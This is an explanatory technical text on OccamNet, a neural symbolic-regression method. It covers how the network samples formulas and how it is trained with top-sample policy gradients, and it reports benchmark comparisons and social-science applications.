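OccamNet has much the same layout as the Equation Learner (EQL), but EQL feeds its primitives weighted sums, while OccamNet gives each argument of a primitive a single earlier value, chosen at random. The weights only set the probability of each choice, so one set of weights represents many formulas, each with its own probability. *OccamNet* (Dugan, Dangovski and colleagues, 2020) describes the design most fully. It is the same paper as the one by Costa and colleagues, which the group revised and retitled in 2023.

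### From inputs to an expression graph

The network starts from its inputs and a few user-supplied constants, such as 1 or π. Each later layer consists of *argument nodes* and primitives. The argument nodes supply the values from which the primitives compute their results. Addition has two argument nodes, sine has one, and an if-statement has four, two for the numbers it compares and two for the possible results. The network ends with a final layer of argument nodes, one for each output.

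An argument node picks exactly one of the values available to it and passes it on unchanged. It has a weight *w* for each candidate, and the softmax function turns these weights into probabilities that sum to one:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*w*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ/*T*)

*T* is a positive number called the temperature. At *T* = 1, this is the ordinary softmax.

Once every node has sampled an edge, the sampled edges that lead to the output form an expression graph. The nodes sample independently, so the probability of a graph is the product of the probabilities of its edges.

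A small network shows how this works. It has two inputs, *x*₀ and *x*₁, and one layer with one addition and one multiplication. Connections run only between neighbouring layers, and all weights are equal. The output node picks the addition or the multiplication with probability 1/2 each, and the two argument nodes of that operation each pick *x*₀ or *x*₁, also with probability 1/2. This gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 graphs with probability 1/8 each:

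| Function | Graphs | Total probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2*x*₀ | *x*₀ + *x*₀ | 1/8 |
| 2*x*₁ | *x*₁ + *x*₁ | 1/8 |
| *x*₀ + *x*₁ | *x*₀ + *x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₀ | 1/4 |
| *x*₀² | *x*₀ · *x*₀ | 1/8 |
| *x*₁² | *x*₁ · *x*₁ | 1/8 |
| *x*₀*x*₁ | *x*₀ · *x*₁ and *x*₁ · *x*₀ | 1/4 |

The product *x*₀*x*₁ has probability 1/4 because the two argument orders count as separate graphs.

When the output node selects the addition, the multiplication still receives two inputs and computes a product that is never used. Dugan and colleagues estimate that, because of such waste, their program did more than eight times as many calculations as necessary on benchmarks with eight primitives.

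Independent picks also limit which distributions the network can represent. No choice of weights makes *x*₀² and *x*₁² equally likely while ruling out *x*₀*x*₁, because each argument node's pick would have to depend on the other's. A recurrent network or a transformer that writes formulas symbol by symbol could represent this distribution. In the OccamLLM paper, Dugan and colleagues argue that a calculator doesn't need this flexibility, since it should settle on one function at a time. They also value being able to see from OccamNet's weights which functions are probable.

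### Short formulas without a sparsity penalty

For the target 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1, EQL had to remove 18 of its 23 weights. OccamNet needs no sparsity penalty or pruning to get a short formula, because each argument takes one value, which leaves no small terms to remove. With three layers of primitives that take at most two arguments, a formula has at most seven operations when written out in full.

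The trade-off is that OccamNet's connections cannot multiply values by coefficients, so the 2 and the 1 in the target have to come from somewhere else. The user can supply them as constants or include primitives such as *cx*, where a separate step fits the constant *c*. Without either, the network may build constants from the primitives it has. On one benchmark dataset, it returned a formula that begins with cos(*x*₁/*x*₁) · cos(*x*₁/*x*₁), a roundabout way to write 0.29. Short formulas are therefore not always as simple as they could be. *AI-Assisted Discovery of Quantitative and Formal Models in Social Science* (Balla, Huang and colleagues, 2022) adds optional penalties on the number of primitives and constants for users who want even simpler formulas.

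The same network can also run without sampling. Each argument node then averages all its candidates, weighted by their softmax probabilities, and ordinary backpropagation trains the whole network. Dugan and colleagues tried this and found that the solutions were less sparse and often stuck in poor local minima. The average is usually not one of the candidate formulas. If the output node weights addition and multiplication equally, the inputs 6 and 7 give 27.5, halfway between 13 and 42, so replacing the average with either operation changes the result.

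Some newer systems still have this problem. *In-Context Symbolic Regression for Robustness-Improved Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) describes a KAN in which every connection computes a softmax mixture of operators during training, and a final step reduces each mixture to a single operator. Such a system can use ordinary gradients throughout training, but its accuracy may drop at the final step. OccamNet avoids this drop because every formula it tests during training is already in its final form.

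### Skipping layers and repeating primitives

In the small network, every formula has exactly one operation, so the network cannot return *x*₀ alone. *Skip connections* fix this by letting an argument node pick from the inputs and from the primitives of every earlier layer. The user then doesn't need to know in advance how deep the right formula is, and later layers can reuse earlier results. In one of Dugan and colleagues' fits, the network built sin(*x*₂) + *x*₃ + *x*₁ in its first two layers and used it three times.

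The target 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1 also needs a skip connection. With the constants 1 and 2 among the inputs, the first layer can compute sin *x*₁ and 2 · *x*₂, the second can multiply them, and the third can add the constant 1, which has to reach it directly from the inputs.

One copy of each primitive per layer is sometimes not enough. The formula *x*₀² + *x*₁² is two operations deep, but it needs two multiplications in the first layer. The user can either repeat primitives within a layer or add a third layer, so that the network computes *x*₀² in the first, *x*₁² in the second and the sum in the third.

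The OccamLLM paper defines a *complete* OccamNet, which has skip connections and enough copies of each primitive to represent every formula up to its depth. If the network has *L* layers and its primitives take at most *A* arguments, layer *l* contains *A*^(*L*−*l*) copies of each primitive. The last layer needs only one copy of each, because a single output uses only one of its results. The primitive that produces that result may take *A* different results from the layer before, and each of those may require *A* more. If *A* = 2, the first layer of a two-layer network has two copies of each primitive, which is enough for *x*₀² + *x*₁², and the first layer of a six-layer network has 32.

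Completeness does not guarantee that training will find a given formula. *Architecture-Induced Recoverability Bias in Differentiable Symbolic Regression* (2026) compares three ways of wiring the same three-level tree, built from the exp-minus-log operation that Ipek described. In one, *x* can enter at every level and *y* only at the bottom, while another treats the two variables alike. All three can express every target, so any difference in what they recover comes from the wiring.

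### Few weights, many formulas

A network with skip connections and *L* layers has

*M* · [*u* + (*u* + *N*) + … + (*u* + (*L* − 1)*N*)] + *v* · (*u* + *LN*)

weights, where *u* is the number of inputs and constants, *v* the number of outputs, *N* the number of primitives per layer and *M* the number of argument nodes per layer. (The published formula has *L* + 1 instead of *L* in the last term, apparently left over from the 2020 text, which counted the layers differently.) The total grows roughly as *NML*². It grows much faster in the complete version, because *N* and *M* are then larger in the early layers.

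The number of formulas grows faster still. If every primitive takes two arguments, both arguments can be any formula from the previous depth, so *F* formulas at one depth become *u* + *NF*² at the next. For the small network with skip connections, this gives:

| Layers | Formulas up to this depth | Weights, one copy of each primitive | Weights, complete version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | 12 |
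| 2 | 202 | 30 | 48 |
| 3 | 81,610 | 56 | 184 |
| 4 | 13.3 billion | 90 | 712 |

These figures count *x*₀ · *x*₁ and *x*₁ · *x*₀ separately. With one copy of each primitive, two layers can represent 154 of the 202 formulas.

With one-argument primitives, the number of functions grows more slowly with depth, but still exponentially. With sine, cosine and a single input, two layers produce 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 functions. Balla and colleagues put the number of expressions at *B*^*D* for *B* functions per layer and depth *D*, which is a low estimate when primitives take two arguments. By their bound, the computation in a training step grows only with the square of *B* and of *D*. This is an advantage of storing the formulas as probabilities on shared connections, but each step samples only a tiny fraction of the formulas. For one dataset with four inputs, Dugan and colleagues counted 2 × 10³⁰ paths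 through the network.

Extra depth also makes training harder. OccamNet found sin(3*x* + 2) in ten of ten runs with three layers, taking about 390 training steps, but in eight of ten with six layers, taking about 3,100 steps. Dugan and colleagues explain that deeper networks can build more formulas that nearly fit, and that training can get stuck on these. They did not test the limits of depth rigorously.

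### Temperature

The temperature controls how strongly a difference in weights affects what a node picks. With two candidates whose weights are 1 and 0, a node picks the first 73% of the time at *T* = 1, 52% of the time at *T* = 10 and almost always at *T* = 0.1. High temperatures spread the samples over many formulas, while low ones concentrate them on the formulas that are currently most probable. The temperature does not affect sparsity, since each node picks one value at any temperature.

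Dugan and colleagues keep the temperature constant during training and usually set it higher for the output node than for the rest of the network. Otherwise the output node might converge to a shallow formula before the earlier layers can build a better one. In most of their experiments, the output node had a temperature between 1 and 10, and the other layers had a temperature of 1. The exact value seems to matter little. For sin(3*x* + 2), all ten runs succeeded at each of the output temperatures 0.5, 1 and 3, after about 300, 390 and 450 steps respectively. Varying the temperature over the course of a run slowed training and brought no benefit.

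### Starting weights

Equal weights make complex formulas less likely, because every additional edge multiplies the probability by a number below one. In the small network with skip connections, the output node has four candidates. The formula *x*₀ has probability 1/4, while each of the eight sums and products has probability 1/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/16. The gap is much wider in larger networks. A three-layer network might have sine, addition and multiplication in each layer and *x*₁, *x*₂, 1 and 2 as inputs. At equal weights, the graph described above for 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1 then has a probability of about one in four million, while the formula *x*₁ can come straight from the inputs with probability 1/13.

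The researchers found that OccamNet sometimes failed to reach complex formulas for this reason, even when those formulas fitted well. They therefore wrote a procedure that equalises the formulas' probabilities, working layer by layer from the inputs. If every formula that ends at a given primitive has probability *q*, the procedure makes the probability of the next connection from that primitive proportional to 1/*q*. In the small network, the inputs have *q* = 1 and the two operations have *q* = 1/4, so the output node should be four times as likely to connect to each operation as to each input. The connection probabilities become 0.1 for each input and 0.4 for each operation, which gives all ten formulas a probability of 0.1. At *T* = 1, this requires the weights of the operations to exceed those of the inputs by ln 4, or about 1.39.

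Making all formulas equally likely creates the opposite problem. Most possible formulas contain a two-argument primitive, so most samples do too. In the small network, the output node picks an operation 80% of the time, up from 50%. Dugan and colleagues reduce the effect by dividing all the starting weights by a constant *E*. With *E* = 5, the share of operations falls to 57%. They report that *E* = 1 and *E* = 5 work best for exploring all types of formulas, but most of their experiments outside the regression benchmarks used equal weights.

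### Why the stated probability is approximate

The program only approximates the probability of a graph. It works forwards from the inputs and gives each primitive the product of its arguments' probabilities. If two argument nodes are connected to the same earlier result, the program multiplies by the probability of the choices behind that result twice, although those choices were sampled only once, so the computed probability is too low.

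Suppose the small network has a second layer with one addition and one multiplication, with equal weights and no skip connections. In the graph for (*x*₀ + *x*₁) · (*x*₀ + *x*₁), the single addition in the first layer supplies both factors. The graph has five edges, so its true probability is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32. The program counts the two edges into the addition twice and gets 1/128. For (*x*₀ + *x*₁) · (*x*₀ · *x*₁), which reuses only the inputs, the true probability and the program's figure are both 1/128. The program gives all 80 graphs in this network a probability of 1/128, but each of the 16 that reuse a result comes up four times as often as each of the others.

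The equalising procedure also uses the stated probabilities. The OccamLLM paper notes that the true probabilities cannot be made equal if two or more layers contain primitives with several arguments. In the two-layer network, when the left factor comes from the addition, taking the right factor from the multiplication adds two picks with a combined probability of 1/4. To compensate, the right argument node would have to pick the multiplication four times as often as the addition. When the left factor comes from the multiplication, the right node would instead have to pick the addition four times as often. It cannot do both, because its probabilities do not depend on what the left node picks. Dugan and colleagues say that the approximation has no substantial effect on training.

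### Selecting the final formula

After training, the program returns the graph to which the network assigns the highest probability. It finds this graph without listing all the others. At each argument node, it multiplies the probability of each candidate connection by the probability of the most probable formula ending where that connection starts, and keeps the largest product. When it reaches the output, it has the most probable formula overall. This takes about as much computation as drawing a sample.

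Following the most probable connection at each node may not give the most probable formula. Suppose the output node connects to the multiplication with probability 0.4 and to *x*₀ with probability 0.3, and the most likely connection for each argument of the multiplication has probability 0.6. The most probable product then has probability 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.144, so *x*₀ is more probable. Dugan and colleagues used this simpler rule in the experiments that started from equal weights. OccamLLM instead samples 100 formulas and keeps the most probable one.

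All of these methods select a graph, but the selected graph may not represent the most probable function, because several graphs can represent the same function. Suppose the output node always picks multiplication, and each of its arguments is *x*₀ with probability 0.55 and *x*₁ with probability 0.45. The most probable graph is *x*₀ · *x*₀, at 0.30. But two graphs represent *x*₀*x*₁, each with probability 0.25, so the network samples that function about half the time. Once training has concentrated nearly all the probability on one graph, that graph also represents the most probable function. Before then, a reader who sees only the selected formula may miss the function that the network produces most often.

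## How OccamNet is trained, and which formulas it finds

An untrained OccamNet spreads probability over many formulas. Training has to concentrate nearly all of it on one that fits the data.

### One training step

Dugan and colleagues repeat four operations until the best samples have all scored the same for 30 steps in a row:

1. The program samples *R* formulas from the network. In most tests with known formulas, *R* was between 50 and 150.
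2. It runs each formula on a batch of training examples, often 1,000 of them, and computes a score.
3. It keeps the *λ* formulas with the highest scores, usually five or ten, and ignores the rest.
4. It changes the weights so that the kept formulas become more probable.

The score is called the *fitness*, *K*. For a formula *f* and examples with inputs *x* and correct outputs *y*, it is

*K*(*f*) = Σ exp(−(*f*(*x*) − *y*)²/(2*σ*²)) / √(2π*σ*²)

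Each term is a bell curve centred on the right answer, with width *σ*. Suppose the right answer is 13 and *σ* is 1. A formula that returns 13 scores the full height of the curve, one that returns 12 scores 61% of it, and one that returns 42 scores almost nothing. With *σ* = 0.1, returning 12 also scores almost nothing. A narrow curve therefore rewards only near-exact formulas, which are rare among the samples, while a wide curve also rewards approximations, on which training can get stuck. For the target sin(3*x* + 2), the choice of *σ* hardly mattered, as all ten runs succeeded at *σ* = 0.0001, 0.001 and 0.1, in 390 to 450 steps.

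Because the program adds the terms over the batch, a formula that is right on half the examples gets half the full score, however wrong it is on the others. This helps with targets that have several cases. If the target is *x*² for positive *x* and −*x* otherwise, the formula *x*² already gets about half, and the network can build on it.

The loss for each kept formula is

*H* = −*K*(*f*) · log *q*(*f*)

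where *q*(*f*) is the formula's probability. The loss falls as *q* rises, and it falls faster for formulas with a high fitness.

### What the gradient passes through

The fitness depends on the formula and the data. Once the program has drawn the formula, *K* is just a number, and only log *q* still depends on the weights *W*. The gradient is therefore

∇*H* = −*K*(*f*) · ∇*q*(*f*)/*q*(*f*) = −*K*(*f*) · ∇log *q*(*f*)

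The probability *q* is a product of connection probabilities, so log *q* is a sum with one term per connection. At an argument node that picked candidate *i*, the term is

log *p*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ/*T* − log Σⱼ exp(*w*ⱼ/*T*)

Its slope is (1 − *p*ᵢ)/*T* with respect to the weight of the picked candidate and −*p*ⱼ/*T* with respect to that of each other candidate *j*. A step of gradient descent with step size *η* thus adds *ηK*(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*T* to the weight of the picked candidate and subtracts *ηKp*ⱼ/*T* from each of the others. The weight of an improbable pick therefore increases much more than that of a nearly certain one.

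The primitives don't appear in these slopes, so the program only has to compute each primitive's result, not its slope, whether the primitive is a sine, a maximum or an exclusive-or on bits. OccamNet can therefore use if-statements, sorting operations and functions that grow very fast, whereas the Equation Learner has to differentiate every function it contains.

OccamNet is therefore differentiable only in the sense that the log-probability of a sampled formula is a smooth function of the connection weights. The formula's output jumps whenever a node selects a different value. In a larger system, a host network that sets the connection weights can be trained with this loss, and OccamLLM uses a modified version of it for that purpose. But a network that supplies the *inputs* to the formula gets no gradient from the loss, because the inputs affect only *K*.

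As a side effect of the approximate probability described in the previous section, the weights behind a reused result get larger gradients, because log *q* contains their terms once for every use.

### A worked update

The small network from the previous section has one addition, one multiplication and two inputs, and gives each of its eight graphs a probability of 0.125. Suppose the target is *x*₀*x*₁, a correct formula has *K* = 1, and all weights start at 0, with *T* = 1 and a step size of 1.

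Suppose the program updates on the graph *x*₀ · *x*₁ alone. Multiplication had a probability of 0.5 at the output node, so its weight rises by 0.5 and the weight of addition falls by 0.5. The softmax then gives multiplication a probability of *e*/(1 + *e*) ≈ 0.73. The same happens at both argument nodes, so the graph's probability becomes 0.73³ ≈ 0.39.

The graph *x*₁ · *x*₀ is equally correct. If the program updates on both graphs at once, both push the output node towards multiplication, and the probability of multiplication rises to 0.88. But at each argument node, one graph pushes towards *x*₀ and the other towards *x*₁, so the pushes cancel.

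| Probability of | Start | Update on *x*₀ · *x*₁ only | Update on both graphs | Both, the second at half strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| multiplication at the output | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| *x*₀ as first argument | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| *x*₁ as second argument | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| the graph *x*₀ · *x*₁ | 0.125 | 0.39 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| the graph *x*₁ · *x*₀ | 0.125 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
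| either graph | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.43 |

After one step, the total probability of the right function is almost the same in all three cases. If the two graphs kept getting equal updates, the argument nodes would stay at 0.5, and the network would keep sampling *x*₀² or *x*₁² half of the time. In practice, one order is eventually sampled more often by chance, gets more updates and becomes dominant. The last column shows a refinement that speeds this up. Dugan and colleagues divide the fitness of the *i*-th best formula by *i*, so two tied formulas no longer get equal updates. They introduced the division to favour the best samples and report that it makes training converge faster.

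This example is simpler than a real update. With 1,000 examples and *σ* = 0.01, a perfect formula has a fitness *K* of about 40,000. Training uses Adam, a form of gradient descent that rescales the step for each weight, so the size of *K* matters less than how it differs between formulas.

### Why only the best samples count

The update is a variant of REINFORCE, the score-function gradient that Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE raises the average score of the samples, Σ *q*(*f*)*K*(*f*). The slope of this average is

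Σ *K*(*f*) ∇*q*(*f*) = Σ *q*(*f*) *K*(*f*) ∇log *q*(*f*)

The right-hand side is an average over formulas drawn from *q*, so a program can estimate it from samples without differentiating *K*. Standard REINFORCE uses every sample for this estimate, but Costa and colleagues found that training this way easily ended in poor local minima.

Suppose that in a batch of 50 samples, one formula is correct and scores 1, twenty are rough approximations that score 0.2 each, and the rest score 0. If every sample counts, the approximations contribute a total of 4 to the update, and the correct formula contributes 1. If only the best five count, the correct formula still contributes 1, but the four approximations contribute only 0.8. Dividing each contribution by the sample's rank reduces the approximations' total to 0.26. The resulting update is no longer the gradient of the average score. It favours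 weights that occasionally produce an excellent formula over weights that reliably produce decent ones, which makes sense when the user needs only one formula.

Training on the top samples comes from risk-seeking policy gradients, which Brenden Petersen and colleagues developed for their Deep Symbolic Regression system. Costa and colleagues described Petersen's work as concurrent and called their own procedure an evolutionary strategy. The revised paper credits Petersen with the procedure and presents it as reinforcement learning, but the steps are the same. The two systems differ mainly in how they generate formulas. Deep Symbolic Regression uses a recurrent network to write them one symbol at a time, while OccamNet samples all its connections and evaluates the complete formula in one pass, which suits a graphics processor.

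The main alternative to sampling is continuous relaxation, which runs backpropagation through weighted mixtures of candidates, as the version of OccamNet without sampling does. One pass then estimates how the loss would change if a node gave more weight to any of its candidates, including those it hardly uses. But every candidate needs a usable derivative, so division causes trouble again and bit operations can't be used. With sampling, OccamNet doesn't need these derivatives, but it learns only from the formulas it draws.

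Drawing the right formula can take a long time. The graph for 2 sin(*x*₁) *x*₂ + 1 in the previous section started with a probability of about one in four million. At 100 samples per step, it would come up about once in 40,000 steps if the probabilities stayed fixed. But formulas share connections, so an update on a partly correct formula also raises the probability of the correct one. In the small network, an update on *x*₀ · *x*₀ with *K* = 0.5 raises the probability of *x*₀ · *x*₁ from 0.125 to 0.146, because both use multiplication and have *x*₀ as the first argument. In one run that Dugan and colleagues tracked, the probability of the correct formula rose more than a hundredfold before the program first drew it.

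Larger samples reduce the number of training steps but not the total number of formulas sampled. For sin(3*x* + 2), training took about 680 steps with 50 formulas per step (34,000 in total), 390 steps with 100 (39,000), and 200 steps with 250 (50,000). Adding a constant and three unneeded primitives raised the number of steps from 390 to 710.

### Fitting constants

To find a formula such as 10.5*x*³·¹, the user includes primitives with an adjustable constant, such as *cx*, *x* + *c* and *x*ᶜ. In each training step, the program first fits the constants of every sampled formula to the batch by gradient descent. It then computes the fitness and updates the connection weights. It stores the fitted constants as starting values for the next time it samples the same formula. This inner round of training differentiates the primitives with respect to their constants, though any other fitting method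 would also work.

OccamNet found 10.5*x*³·¹ in all ten trials, but took 553 seconds on average, compared with five seconds for 2*x*² + 3*x*, which needs no fitting.

Some formulas are undefined on part of the data. For example, when *x* is negative, *x*ᶜ is a real number only for certain values of *c*, such as whole numbers. When a formula is undefined, the program tries up to 100 other random sets of constants. If none works, the formula gets a negative fitness, which makes it less probable. When the program skipped such formulas instead, they became more probable, because the penalties described below lowered the probability of many others.

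### Loops and implicit relations

OccamNet can also learn a function that a program applies repeatedly. The program feeds each sampled formula's output back in as its input, up to a maximum of *D* times set by the user, and treats the result after each repetition as a separate candidate. One target applies the rule *g*(*x*) = *x*² if *x* < 2 and *x*/2 otherwise four times. Starting from 1.5, it gives 2.25, 1.125, 1.27 and 1.60. The network only has to find *g* and the number 4, while a formula written out in full would need four nested if-statements.

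An *implicit* relation, such as *x*₀*x*₁ = 1, has no output to predict. Instead, the program looks for a function that equals 1 at every data point. The trouble is that *x*₀/*x*₀ also equals 1 everywhere and describes nothing. Dugan and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty from the fitness:

*K*′ = *K* − *s* · *r*(*f*)

Here *s* is the highest possible fitness, and *r* is a sum of penalties. A trivial operation, one that an algebra program can simplify away, adds 0.7 to *r*. Each primitive and each constant adds between 0.1 and 0.15. If a primitive adds 0.15, the correct *x*₀*x*₁ ends up with 0.85 of the maximum fitness and *x*₀/*x*₀ with 0.15. When *K*′ is negative, the update makes the formula less probable.

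After the researchers added the penalty for trivial operations, the network began finding nearly trivial formulas. For example, cos(*x*/2) stays close to 1 for *x* between −1 and 1, but no algebra program can simplify it. A further penalty checks whether a primitive's outputs cluster around a suspicious value. If *x* is spread evenly over that range, the average of cos(*x*/2) is 0.96, and the penalty is about 0.73. None of these checks has a useful gradient, but the training method does not need one.

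### Tests on known formulas

Dugan and colleagues compared OccamNet with four other systems. Eureqa is a fast commercial program that evolves formulas. Epsilon-Lexicase is a genetic algorithm that selects parents by testing them on one part of the data after another. AI Feynman 2.0 trains a neural network on the data, uses it to look for symmetries and separable parts, and searches for the remaining pieces by brute force. The fourth is Deep Symbolic Regression. These are the successes in ten trials per target:

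| Target | OccamNet | Eureqa | Epsilon-Lexicase | AI Feynman | Deep Symbolic Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2*x*² + 3*x* | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| sin(3*x* + 2) | 8 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| sin *x* + sin 2*x* + sin 3*x* | 7 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| (*x*² + *x*)/(*x* + 2) | 9 | 7 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| *x*₀²(*x*₀ + 1)/*x*₁⁵ | 3 | 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| *x*₀²/2 + (*x*₁ + 1)²/2 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 10 | 0 |

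Only OccamNet succeeded at least once on every target, as the researchers emphasise, and this is useful to someone who can run a program several times. But OccamNet comes fourth in total successes, with 43 of 60. AI Feynman and Deep Symbolic Regression each had 50, Eureqa had 44 and Epsilon-Lexicase had 35. Small differences mean little with ten trials per target. For example, on sin(3*x* + 2) with 50 samples per step, OccamNet succeeded eight times in this test and ten times in a separate test of the settings.

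On its worst target, OccamNet often replaced *x*₀²(*x*₀ + 1) with *x*₀³. The two are close in relative terms when *x*₀ is large, and training converged on the shorter one. OccamNet found (*x*² + *x*)/(*x* + 2) in nine of ten trials, although Dugan and colleagues had expected the same problem there because the formula approaches *x* − 1 for large *x*. They suspect that Deep Symbolic Regression failed on the last target because that formula is long unless a system can reuse parts of it, as OccamNet can.

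OccamNet was rarely the fastest method, with average times from 5 to 305 seconds. Eureqa usually took about a second when it succeeded, and Deep Symbolic Regression took 2 to 84 seconds on the five targets it solved. AI Feynman took up to 54 minutes.

The advantage of not differentiating the primitives is clearer on targets with cases, bits and loops, which AI Feynman could not attempt because it lacks the necessary primitives:

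| Target | OccamNet | Eureqa | Epsilon-Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3*x* if *x* > 0, else *x* | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| *x*² if *x* > 0, else −*x* | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| *x* if *x* > 0, else sin *x* | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| sort three numbers | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| 4-bit shift register | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| the rule *g* above, applied four times | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| *x* + 2 if *x* < 2, else *x* − 1, applied twice | 10 | 6 | 10 |

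The shift register moves four bits one place to the right and fills the gap with the exclusive-or of the original first and last bits, so 1011 becomes 0101. In the failed sorting runs, only the middle number was wrong. Epsilon-Lexicase scored zero on the first three targets, but this may overstate its weakness, because the researchers restricted it to short formulas and suspect that it tends to find longer, equivalent ones. On an eighth target, with two outputs that each have two cases, OccamNet succeeded three times and Eureqa once.

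OccamNet did best on implicit relations, where it was compared only with Eureqa. It found four of the five relations in every trial and the fifth, *x*₁/*x*₀ = 1, in nine. Eureqa found the circle *x*₀² + *x*₁² = 1 in six trials and never found the momentum equation *m*₁*v*₁ − *m*₂*v*₂ = 0. Eureqa estimates slopes from neighbouring data points, so it needs the data in a sensible order, and data for the momentum equation's four variables has no obvious order. OccamNet treats each point separately, so the order doesn't matter.

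The researchers also had OccamNet fit *e*ˣ, which it could only approximate with the primitives it had, namely addition, multiplication by a constant and powers. It found 1 + *x* + *x*²/2, the first three terms of the Taylor series, but could not find the next term, *x*³/6.

### Tests on real data

The second set of tests used 15 datasets from the public Penn Machine Learning Benchmarks. Each has 47 to 1,059 examples and 2 to 117 input variables, on subjects such as faculty salaries, car prices and the geographical origin of music. Most of them probably have no exact formula. All the methods that return formulas had the same eight primitives, and OccamNet and Epsilon-Lexicase could not fit constants.

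When OccamNet and Epsilon-Lexicase each tested a million formulas on one processor core, OccamNet had the lower error on unseen test data in 6 of the 15 datasets and Epsilon-Lexicase in 9. On a graphics processor, OccamNet had the lower test error in 10 and ran more than nine times faster on average. The second comparison reflects the hardware as well as the method, because the graphics processor tested between 8 million and 179 million formulas over a run of 1,000 steps, depending on the dataset, while the researchers' Python version of Epsilon-Lexicase still tested a million on a single core. Some of the advantage comes from the method, because OccamNet's running time grows in proportion to the number of formulas per step, while that of Epsilon-Lexicase grows with the square of that number.

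Testing more formulas per step did not always reduce the error on new data. As the sample grew from 250 to 64,000 formulas, the training error fell for all 15 datasets. The validation error fell and then rose for six of them, and did not fall at all for two more. Most of these datasets had about 200 examples or fewer, and with so many candidates, some formulas fit that little data by luck.

Dugan and colleagues also ran XGBoost, which combines many decision trees and produces no readable formula. It usually finished within seconds, and it had a lower test error than OccamNet run on a graphics processor for 12 of the 15 datasets. On the music data, the hardest of the set, the error was 0.228 for XGBoost and 0.440 for OccamNet. Users who choose OccamNet for its formula therefore often give up some accuracy.

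What the user gets in return varies. On one dataset, OccamNet and Epsilon-Lexicase independently arrived at the same function:

*y* = cos(sin(*x*₁ − *x*₂)) · (sin *x*₂ + *x*₀ + *x*₁) · cos(*x*₂/*x*₂)

Two different searches are very unlikely to agree by chance among so many candidates, so this formula is probably close to the best fit these primitives allow. But it is hard to say what the sine of a difference inside a cosine would mean for the people or things in the data. The last factor is the constant 0.54.

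Other fits used the same component more often than seemed necessary. Dugan and colleagues attribute this to the very large step size in these tests, which may have locked in a useful component before training had explored alternatives. The approximate probability also favors reused results, which may contribute. Formulas found on the graphics processor, where each step uses many more samples, had less repetition.

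### An application in social science

Balla and colleagues gave OccamNet data for which researchers already had accepted formulas. The best-known case is the Cobb-Douglas function, which relates a country's output *Y* to its capital *K* and labour *L*. Charles Cobb and Paul Douglas fitted it in 1928 to 24 years of American manufacturing data and obtained *Y* = 1.01 *K*⁰·²⁵ *L*⁰·⁷⁵. OccamNet returned *K*⁰·²⁴⁹ *L*⁰·⁷⁵⁴ only after Balla and colleagues limited the primitives to those in the Cobb-Douglas function. With a free choice of primitives and a mild penalty on length, it found a shorter formula that fit these data better than Cobb-Douglas. Economists have theoretical reasons to prefer Cobb-Douglas, and 24 data points are too few to outweigh those reasons.

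For growth and epidemics, OccamNet searched for differential equations. It first estimates the rates of change from the data and then searches for a formula that predicts them. From 21 yearly counts of lynx and hares in Canada, it recovered the standard predator-prey equations, apart from two small extra constants. It had more difficulty with British measles data from 1948 to 1958. The standard model has a term for infections and a term for recoveries, but when OccamNet fitted each of the five two-year cycles separately, it found the infection term in only one.

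Balla and colleagues solved this by pooling the cycles. The program samples one formula for all five, fits separate constants for each cycle, and scores the formula by its combined error across them. This produced both terms of the standard model, along with some smaller terms. The method suits data from several countries or periods that follow the same law with different constants.

They used it again on capital growth in 18 industrialised countries. In the Solow-Swan model, capital *k* grows by savings, *sy*, and shrinks by (*n* + *g* + *δ*)*k*, where *n* is population growth, *g* is technological growth and *δ* is depreciation. OccamNet's answer depended on the penalties:

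| Penalty | Formula for the growth of *k* |
|---|---|
| none | *c*₁(*k*²/*y* + *k*) − *c*₂ |
| on constants | *sy* − *kn* |
| on constants and primitives | *sy* |

Balla and colleagues take the middle row as evidence for the Solow-Swan model, because the program found a similar formula without being given the model's form. This evidence is fairly weak, because the formula in the first row had a lower error than the Solow-Swan model itself, and somebody had to choose the penalty that produced the formula in the middle row. The researchers recommend running the program at several penalty levels and comparing the results, and they leave experts in the field to decide which formula makes sense.

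### OccamNet and current symbolic regression

In these tests, Dugan and colleagues compared OccamNet with methods from 2021 or earlier. They did not run it on SRBench, the benchmark used to test MorphingNet, so the two methods' success rates cannot be compared directly. A run of OccamNet was successful only if it returned the correct function, and most of the target functions were short. Under SRBench's accuracy measure, a long formula that predicts well also counts as a success, even if it is not the correct function.

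Gao and colleagues describe transformers that, once trained on many examples, propose formulas directly, and language models that suggest formulas to an evolutionary search. Dugan and colleagues left such transformers out of their comparison because these models handle only the primitives they saw in training, whereas OccamNet accepts new ones for each problem. Evolutionary search has also improved. Aldeia (2025), in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression*, compared 25 methods on an updated SRBench and found that no competitor beat his evolutionary program on both accuracy and simplicity. *Neuro-Evolutionary Approach to Physics-Aware Symbolic Regression* (2025) lists OccamNet among the earlier neural methods and describes its design as partly inspired by the Equation Learner.

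Gao and colleagues also object that a graphics processor lets a search method evaluate each formula faster but doesn't reduce the number of formulas it must try. This objection applies to OccamNet because, although its gradient steers the sampling, the program must still run every sampled formula on the data. MorphingNet instead adjusts a single formula continuously, which requires smooth functions.

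A current evolutionary program or MorphingNet is probably a better first choice than OccamNet for someone who wants a formula for a table of numbers. OccamNet is more useful when the primitives have no derivatives, or when another network has to choose a formula for each input.

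## A formula placed after an image network

A formula can take its inputs directly from a table of numbers, but a photograph contains only the brightness of each pixel. A system that applies a formula to images therefore needs an *encoder*, a neural network that turns the raw input into the few quantities the symbolic component uses.

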